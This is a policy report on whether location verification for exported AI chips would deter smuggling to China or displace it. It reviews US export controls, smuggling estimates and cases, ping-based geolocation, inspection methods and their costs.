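# Location Verification for AI Chips: Deterrence and Displacement of Smuggling

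## What are the chip controls, and what do deterrence and displacement mean?

Location verification is any method of confirming where an AI chip is after a company has sold it abroad. An inspector can visit the data centre and read serial numbers, or a trusted computer can check electronically how far away the chip is. The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) quotes an estimate that smugglers still moved more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. Members of Congress now want to require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. These checks could reduce smuggling (deterrence) or shift it to hardware and countries that nobody checks (displacement).

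An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first designed for drawing images and do many simple calculations at once. Buyers usually get chips already mounted in servers, the computers that slot into racks in a data centre. A server often holds eight chips, and smugglers commonly deal in whole servers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS (the Center for a New American Security), cites press reports of a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for a server of eight.

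### Export controls and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. It first restricted advanced AI chips in October 2022 and has revised the restrictions several times. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) names military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction as the uses of concern. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) describes a broader motive, which is that states want to keep a lead in developing and obtaining the most powerful chips. The rules also cover chips that companies outside the US make with US inputs and technology.

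A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the use. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences for some advanced chips. In January 2026 it began judging those applications case by case, provided the exporter meets conditions on security, testing and production, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*. In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and for some data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

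Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow. Smuggling is deliberate diversion, though diversion can also happen through carelessness. A chip can be exported lawfully to one country and diverted months later, when a new owner ships it to another.

### BIS and its checks abroad

BIS relies partly on end-use checks to find out what happened to an export. Some checks take place before shipment, to establish that the buyer is genuine, but most take place afterwards. An analyst uses shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to identify a risky shipment. An export control officer, usually based at a US embassy or consulate, then visits the buyer to check whether the goods are there and being used as declared. The analyst then recommends a rating of favourable, unfavourable or "unverified", which means the officer could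 not get in or could not find the goods. An unfavourable or unverified rating should put the buyer on a watch list or start an investigation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The checks cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported only 12 such officers in June 2025. If that number held all year, each officer made roughly 135 checks, or more than two a week.

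The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment checks against 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one for every 14,600 exports. The bureau never carried out 23 of those checks. Another 76 stayed open past its deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not added buyers with bad results to the watch list.

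The ratio is a poor guide to a chip smuggler's odds of being inspected. It covers all goods, and BIS aims its checks at risky shipments. A smuggler's chips also typically leave with papers for some third country, so they would not appear in these counts at all. The lapses in follow-up are more informative, because managers learned that checks had not been done only when the auditors told them. Any extra leads from location checks would go to the same offices.

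BIS is growing, though from a low base. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024. Much of the recent money went to controls on Russia and to a new office for communications supply chains. The bureau has no long-term workforce plan. Its budget was $235 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration has asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request would raise the number of officers abroad from 25 to more than 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. Before any such expansion, the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted nine overseas posts, with one officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia.

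People in Washington disagree about the bureau's condition. Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to BIS's leaders in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had lost about a fifth of its staff and that licence applications took 62 days on average in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and her staffing figure covers the whole department, not just BIS. BIS officials, who have an interest in giving a favourable account, report a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff during 2026. They also put the 2024 average at 60 days, so nearly all of the slowdown came before the current leadership arrived.

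### From designer to end user

Nvidia, the leading GPU designer, has its chips manufactured by another company, usually outside the United States, so a chip may never pass through US customs. The chip next goes to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Some customers buy from the server builder or directly from Nvidia, while others buy through distributors and resellers. Distributors are large wholesalers, and there are only a few major ones, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They seldom deal with the final customer and mostly sell to resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world. Resellers supply the end user, the organisation that runs the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes this supply chain in its guide to enforcement.

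BIS knows most about a chip when it is first exported. The exporter must file the details electronically before the goods leave the United States, and a licence application names the intended user. Those records show what companies have shipped, but not which chips are in a given building today. BIS does not require buyers to keep inventory logs, except under one programme for approved data centres. In 2025 the CNAS researchers were still proposing a requirement to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is re-exported or changes owner. After two or three resales, an investigator has to trace the chip through private invoices held in several countries, with whatever help the companies and their governments choose to give. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that every transaction is also a new opportunity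 for smuggling.

Nvidia and the server builders are not legally responsible for what a distributor or reseller does with the chips unless they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. The export rules treat awareness of a "high probability" of diversion as equal to actual knowledge, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a law blog. A seller must ask questions when a transaction shows warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, such as an order far larger than the buyer's business could use. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from talking about what the chips are for.

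So a seller has good reason to screen its own customer but much less reason to track the chip after the sale. Resellers remain liable wherever they are, because US export law applies to the goods wherever they go. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign firm on its own authority. But to put someone in prison, the Justice Department must first get custody of them, often through extradition, which some countries refuse.

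Smuggling can begin with the server maker as well as with buyers further down the chain. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder who sat on its board, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through intermediary firms in South-East Asia. BIS describes it as the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. If the charges are true, people inside Super Micro knew about the scheme from the start, and no amount of customer screening by the company would have helped.

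Location verification would supply information that gets lost in the paperwork. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends that a single body know where each chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after the chip has changed hands several times. Verification could also have a legal side effect, since a seller told that chips it sold to a reseller had turned up in the wrong country would find it hard to plead ignorance if that reseller ordered more.

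### Deterrence and displacement

Deterrence means that people do not commit an offence because its expected penalty or cost has risen. A driver who slows down for fear of a speed camera is an example. Economists usually treat the decision as a comparison. A smuggler goes ahead if

G > p × F + C

where G is the gain from the deal, p the chance of being caught, F the penalty and C the cost of carrying out the scheme. Suppose a reseller stands to make $1 million, faces a penalty of $10 million if caught, and has no other costs. At a 5% chance of being caught the expected penalty is $500,000 and the deal looks worthwhile. At 15% it is $1.5 million, and a reseller who thinks this way stops.

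The CSET researchers expect location checks to raise p by generating leads for investigators, and to raise C by making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the added costs would deter "unknowable". The gain from smuggling is large. The CNAS researchers put the likely profits from just three reported cases at $140 million, compared with a yearly enforcement budget of $55 million at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Total penalties have also risen, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025 by BIS's count, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from a single settlement with Cadence, which makes chip-design software. The total is therefore a poor guide to the risk that a small reseller in another country sees.

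Displacement means that offenders switch to another target, place, time or method because their original one has become riskier. Chip smugglers could in principle make any of these changes.

| What changes | Everyday example | A possible equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A thief passes over the bicycle with the heavy lock and takes the one beside it | Smugglers buy models that carry no location check |
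| Place | Drug dealers move two streets away when police stand on their corner | Smugglers buy through a country with weaker enforcement |
| Time | Drivers speed once the camera van has gone home | Buyers stock up before a rule takes effect |
| Method | A fare-dodger stops jumping the barrier and travels on a child's ticket | A customer rents computing power and never owns a chip |

Sometimes the opposite happens, and protecting some targets also reduces crime against unprotected ones. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. If burglars hear that several houses on a street have alarms but cannot tell which, they may leave the whole street alone.

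Economists describe much the same events from the point of view of the person who pays for the protection. They call the effect of that person's precaution on others an externality. A steering lock that is visible through the window has a negative externality when it sends the thief to the next car. The externality is positive when a silent alarm leads to the arrest of a burglar who would have robbed the neighbours. The effect on others depends largely on whether offenders can see the precaution. Offenders who can recognise it before they choose a target can go elsewhere, but a hidden precaution gives them reason to suspect every similar target.

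### Counting the net effect

A fall in theft among protected targets is only the first entry in the account. The rule for the rest is

net effect = R − D + B

where R is the reduction among protected targets, D is the part of that reduction that reappears elsewhere, and B is any benefit to unprotected targets. The displaced share is D divided by R.

In an invented example, smugglers divert 1,000 chips of one model a year before location checks arrive and 600 a year afterward, so R is 400. They replace 250 of the lost chips with unchecked ones, so D is 250 and the displaced share is 62.5%. Other smugglers, unsure which chips carry the check, divert 50 fewer unchecked chips than they otherwise would have, so B is 50. The net effect is 200 fewer diverted chips, half the drop in the checked model alone. A count of unchecked chips would show diversion rising by 200, which is D minus B. D and B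 are hard to separate in real data, but calculating the net effect requires only R and the difference between them.

Measured displacement also depends on whether we count chips or computing power. The controls exist to limit the computing power that certain users can obtain, and chips differ greatly in how much they provide. If smugglers replace 100 checked chips with 100 older ones half as powerful, the displaced share is 100% by number of chips and 50% by computing power. If their customers instead rent the same computing power from a data centre abroad, a count of smuggled chips will show a fall of 100 and no displacement.

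## How many AI chips are diverted, and by which routes?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, at about 466,000. Nobody has counted them, and the true number could plausibly be less than half of that or more than twice as large. Prosecutors and journalists have described more than ten smuggling schemes. Two of them account for most of the chips in the known cases, and the public evidence on both consists largely of allegations.

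### Statistical estimates

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used two methods to estimate how many chips are diverted. Its researchers first listed twelve alleged schemes from indictments and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips. Because the chips differ in power, the researchers converted the total into H100-equivalents. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a newer B200 as about two and a half. The twelve cases come to 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000.

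The researchers then lowered the total because some allegations may be false or overstated and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Their central assumption is that the public knows of about 25% of diversion, with a likely range of 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 10% to 60%). Nobody has measured this rate for chips. The researchers drew partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that an investigator who catches a repeat offender also learns about earlier deals.

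The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed share of smuggled chips that appears in known cases. Suppose, as a simplification, that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The total is then 1.5 million if they are 10% of all smuggled chips, 600,000 if they are 25%, and under 190,000 if they are 80%. The full model gives nearly the same range, with a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

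The second method uses evidence from sellers inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. The researchers multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

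Epoch AI averaged the two methods' results to reach an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Averaging made the interval narrower than either of the original two. But averaging helps only to the extent that the methods err for different reasons, and both rely on some of the same press reports.

CNAS earlier produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips diverted in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in various countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large quantities directly from server builders or chip companies, and send part of the hardware to China. As a rough cross-check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and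 found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though it called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to cover 2025. Epoch AI set the three side by side:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
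| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Zakaria started from the CNAS result and Epoch AI modelled its second method on CNAS's work. An error in CNAS's assumptions about sellers could have affected all three.

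Tavenner credits the widely repeated figure of more than 450,000 smuggled chips only to "one estimate". Of the estimates in the table, Epoch AI's 466,000 is a likelier source than Zakaria's 452,000, because it counts physical chips over the same two years as Tavenner's figure and Tavenner later mentions Epoch AI's model. Zakaria's estimate is numerically closer, but it measures H100-equivalents and corresponds to only 378,000 actual chips. Either estimate is the middle of a wide range of modelled outcomes.

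### Trade and procurement records

Customs data can point to smuggling even when no one has been caught. When a server travels from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. According to Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch AI's overall estimate.

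Smuggling could produce a gap of this kind, because a smuggler has a reason to mislead Malaysian customs and much less reason to mislead Chinese customs. In October 2026, Malaysia announced that it had intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers shipped under a false description, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap.

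The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case. But trade partners' records often differ even for legally traded goods. One country may record where a product was made and the other where it was last loaded, and import values usually include freight. Many servers also contain no AI chips. Juniewicz therefore says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. The 100,000 chips also cannot be added to the known cases, since some may appear in both.

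Kondi's report for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. It draws on records that list particular chips.

The first route is direct purchase by universities and research institutes. Chinese government records show that they bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the relevant credentials. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

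The second route runs through other Asian countries. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, Kondi found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth about $13.4 million in total.

The third is opaque corporate ownership. Kondi used company records to study Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. Her findings bear on who controlled the chips, but they do not establish that any of the chips left the countries they were sold to.

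The first two pathways add up to about $15 million, far less than the billions in the statistical estimates. Kondi argues that her totals are almost certainly too low, because they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly and the government records cover just six months. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much is missing. Her records are more useful for identifying who ends up with the chips, which the models do not cover.

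### The Super Micro case

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro. The $2.5 billion usually cited for it is the value of the servers that an unnamed South-East Asian company bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that the three defendants directed those purchases and that the buyer sent servers on to China. They give a specific figure for only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025. They also allege that the defendants tried to deceive inspectors about where the servers were.

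The total that reached China probably lies between those two sums. The indictment alleges that "most" of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI assumed between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Thailand's limited data-centre capacity also suggests diversion. According to Erich Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of capacity, and Thailand, where press reports place the buyer, has only a few hundred megawatts altogether. Grunewald, who also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, notes that in most of the alleged cases a little-known company orders and receives far more chips than its business seems to need.

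These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself. The company put two of the men on leave, cut ties with the third and said the alleged conduct broke its policies, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

A smaller case shows that the dollar value announced in a smuggling case can far exceed the value of the chips that reached China, even when the defendant admits guilt. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. From the plea agreement, Epoch AI counted only 1,776 chips as having reached China, which would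 be worth about $89 million at $50,000 each.

### Megaspeed and the Huang testimony

Megaspeed, a cloud company that rents out computing power, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia. Such rentals were generally legal at the time. It is still unclear whether Megaspeed also sent chips to China.

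The main evidence comes from Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025, which the US government requested. Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many were in those warehouses. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. Grunewald, who collected these press reports, calls the evidence of smuggling "thinner" than the evidence of renting.

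Other reports give evidence of banned chips in China but do not establish what Megaspeed did. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports the server maker's statement that one of its servers, found in Shanghai with banned chips inside, had originally gone to Malaysia. Gigabyte's records do not show who moved the server afterwards.

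Nvidia's public position on smuggling has changed. It used to say there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a statement quoted in a policy brief by FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, said that to the best of his belief, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was sending them on to China or planned to. He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was doing so. What Nvidia believed would matter to its legal liability, which depends largely on knowledge, but it does not show how many chips were smuggled. Huang also promised to keep investigating Megaspeed and to cooperate with the government.

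Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Jensen Huang said this was because Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let Nvidia's inspectors examine "some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Megaspeed reportedly went on receiving Nvidia chips from other companies that had bought them, so Nvidia's decision may not have cut off its supply.

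Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed or how many had reached China. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), considers that number the most important fact the hearings should have established. He also asks whether Nvidia ignored warning signs. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a new Singapore company. It had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Senate committee may learn more from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It has authorised a subpoena for him if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

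### Why changes in smuggling are hard to measure

Researchers usually treat known cases as a minimum because they exclude undiscovered schemes. Jacob Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg in the interview with Tavenner. If half of all smuggling is hidden, the true total is twice the known amount, and if 90% is hidden, it is ten times the known amount. The known cases are a minimum only if the allegations are true and the chips arrived. Epoch AI therefore calls its list "neither a ceiling nor a floor", though it considers it almost certain that the real total is higher.

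One piece of news can also change the list a great deal. If Nvidia has found all of Megaspeed's chips outside China, the total for known cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. But Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, according to two people who know her, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is more chips than Epoch AI's twelve cases contain, although those cases may already include some of the shipments.

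To find out whether location checks deter smuggling, researchers would have to compare the number of chips smuggled before and after the checks begin. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips, with an interval of 110,000 to 751,000. If checks cut smuggling by 30%, that number would fall by 84,000, far less than the width of the interval.

Known diversions may rise after location checks are introduced even if smuggling falls, because the checks are supposed to increase the share that the authorities detect. Suppose smugglers divert 400,000 chips in a year and the authorities learn about 25% of them, or 100,000. If checks then reduce diversion to 250,000 chips and raise detection to 50%, the number of known diversions rises by 25%, to 125,000, even though smuggling has fallen by more than a third. If the detected share stayed constant, known diversions would change by the same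 percentage as total smuggling, so the authorities could estimate the change without knowing the total.

Displacement can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the checks push 100,000 smuggled chips from a route where the authorities detect 25% of them to one where they detect 10%. The number of detected chips falls from 25,000 to 10,000, so the policy looks successful even though just as many chips reach China. This error is likely because smugglers trying to avoid detection tend to choose routes where detection is lower. Epoch AI's estimate would also exclude any switch to renting, since it covers only chips that physically enter China.

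Cases also take a long time to become public. The purchases in the Super Micro case began in 2024, and prosecutors announced charges in March 2026. Many of the cases announced in the first year or two after location checks began would therefore involve chips smuggled before the checks existed. Smuggling also changes for other reasons. Epoch AI's central estimate rose from 169,000 chips in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, partly because the export rules changed, so anyone who simply compared two years could attribute a change to location checks that had another cause.

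The trade gap between Malaysia and China avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on smugglers getting caught. It could show fairly quickly whether that route was shrinking, but researchers would need the same comparison for Thailand, Vietnam and other possible transit countries to tell whether smuggling had stopped or moved.

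## How can a chip's location be checked, and what does the check miss?

In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer sends an AI chip a message, times the reply, and calculates from the delay how far away the chip could be. This costs less than sending inspectors, and it can usually distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China. But it works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. If smugglers divert a chip before that, the only sign may be that it never replies.

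### Timing the reply

A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to see how long the answer takes. Here the sender is a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to that chip.
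4. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance.

The signature is a form of attestation, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically. Without it, the server could measure how quickly a computer answered but could not identify the computer. The random number is new each time, so the chip cannot sign it before the message arrives.

The signal makes the journey twice, so the calculation is

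distance ≤ signal speed × delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. In optical fibre, which carries most long-distance internet traffic, it travels about 200 km.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and regulators worry that it has gone to Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away. A message from a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong and back travels about 5,000 km, which takes at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 25 in fibre. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Hong Kong. If it arrives after 40, the chip might be in Hong Kong, or in Kuala Lumpur on a busy network. The server can repeat the test and keep only the fastest reply, which is the one least delayed by congestion.

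Ruling out Hong Kong does not rule out all of China. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the reply must arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule it out. The table uses the speed of light, which no signal can exceed.

| Fastest reply to Kuala Lumpur | Farthest the chip can be | Hong Kong (2,500 km) | Hainan (1,900 km) |
|---|---|---|---|
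| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| 15 milliseconds | 2,250 km | Ruled out | Possible |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | Possible | Possible |

Malaysia is an easy case because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so to rule out China, a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near countries with a high risk of diversion, which would also help here. A second landmark narrows the area where the chip could be, since the chip must be within range of both.

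CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back. Accuracy of 20 miles is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to reliably distinguish between two data centres in the same city.

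The check is also better at clearing honest owners than at locating smuggled chips. An owner in Kuala Lumpur with a decent connection can show that its chips are nearby. But a slow reply only leaves a chip's location unconfirmed. Showing that the chip is in China would require a fast reply to a landmark server near the Chinese data centre.

In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the early case for this method. They accept that it is much less precise than GPS but argue that it is harder to falsify and precise enough for export control.

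Chip companies and their critics disagree about whether the method is ready. Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors a bill to require location checks, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has an interest in the answer and says Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's questions. Nvidia's own product, described below, is better evidence that at least a basic version is feasible.

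### Inspections, video and returned chips

The CSET researchers compared five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four standards. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

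In an IAPS paper, Avellar and Grunewald rated a similar list by how hard each method would be for three kinds of adversary to evade: state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell firms, and brokers set up to supply forbidden customers. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade. The ratings are based on Avellar and Grunewald's judgement, not on tests.

| Method | What happens | CSET's four criteria | Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness rating | Intrusion on the owner |
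|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An inspector visits and reads serial numbers | Meets all | High | Invasive |
| Ping | A landmark server times the chip's reply | Meets all | High | Not invasive |
| Random return request | The owner sends in a named chip at short notice | Falls short | High | Relatively invasive |
| Remote video | Cameras in the data centre send live pictures | Falls short | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
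| Video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor directs | Falls short | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The two groups agree on inspections and pings, and broadly on video. They disagree about return requests, which closely resemble CSET's mail-in inspections.

Under a return scheme, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country. BIS would check the chip and send it back, perhaps lending a spare in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would barely disrupt a data centre, since operators already swap out faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year.

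A few requests can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction f of a buyer's chips is missing, the chance that n random requests will name at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If half the chips are missing, four requests to randomly chosen chips have a 94% chance of including at least one missing chip. A 90% chance takes 22 requests if 10% are missing, and about 230 if 1% are missing. The method would therefore work best against buyers who divert most of what they order, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. It would work much less well against a buyer who diverts a few chips from a large, genuine data centre.

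This arithmetic assumes that the owner cannot pass off another chip as the missing one. CSET's doubts are about security, and even Avellar and Grunewald say embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to authenticate chips. They suggest starting with a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

On-site inspections have a similar weakness, even though both groups rate them highly. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that equipment works and verify the identity of the company representatives who show them round. Inspectors could check serial numbers first, then use a cryptographic attestation from a running chip as confirmation. They can sometimes spot a likely problem without a perfect inventory, for example when a company has bought tens of thousands of chips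 but its building could hold only a few hundred.

Checking by video avoids a trip to the site but gives weaker evidence, because video is easier to fake than a room full of servers. Weapons inspectors have still long used it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq put remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

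Checks that start from declared sites can miss activity elsewhere. The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began drawing on wider information about a country's nuclear capabilities. The equivalent for chips would be to compare location data with customs records, company ownership and electricity supply, as the researchers who studied Megaspeed and the Thai buyer did.

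Chip engineers have also proposed a check that needs no landmark server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm one another's presence. A regulator would know only that the systems were still together, not where they were. That might suit a buyer who objects to disclosing locations, but it would give the regulator less evidence of whether the equipment was in an authorised country.

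### Costs and control of the system

CSET concluded that location verification would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and that pings would be better value than inspections. Its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect in each. Pings detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

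One reason is that pings get cheaper per chip as the number of chips grows. In an invented example, a ping network costs $10 million a year however many chips use it, and inspections cost $50 per chip. With 500,000 chips abroad, the network costs $20 per chip, and with a million it costs $10. Inspections still cost $50 per chip, because twice as many chips need roughly twice as many visits.

Running millions of scenarios protects against a wrong guess about one input, such as the price of a visit, but not against a mistake common to every scenario. The comparison also covers only detection, not how many smugglers would give up or change their methods. A cheaper detection may still need an expensive visit to confirm it, which is why CSET recommends using inspections to follow up on pings. Avellar and Grunewald propose much the same combination.

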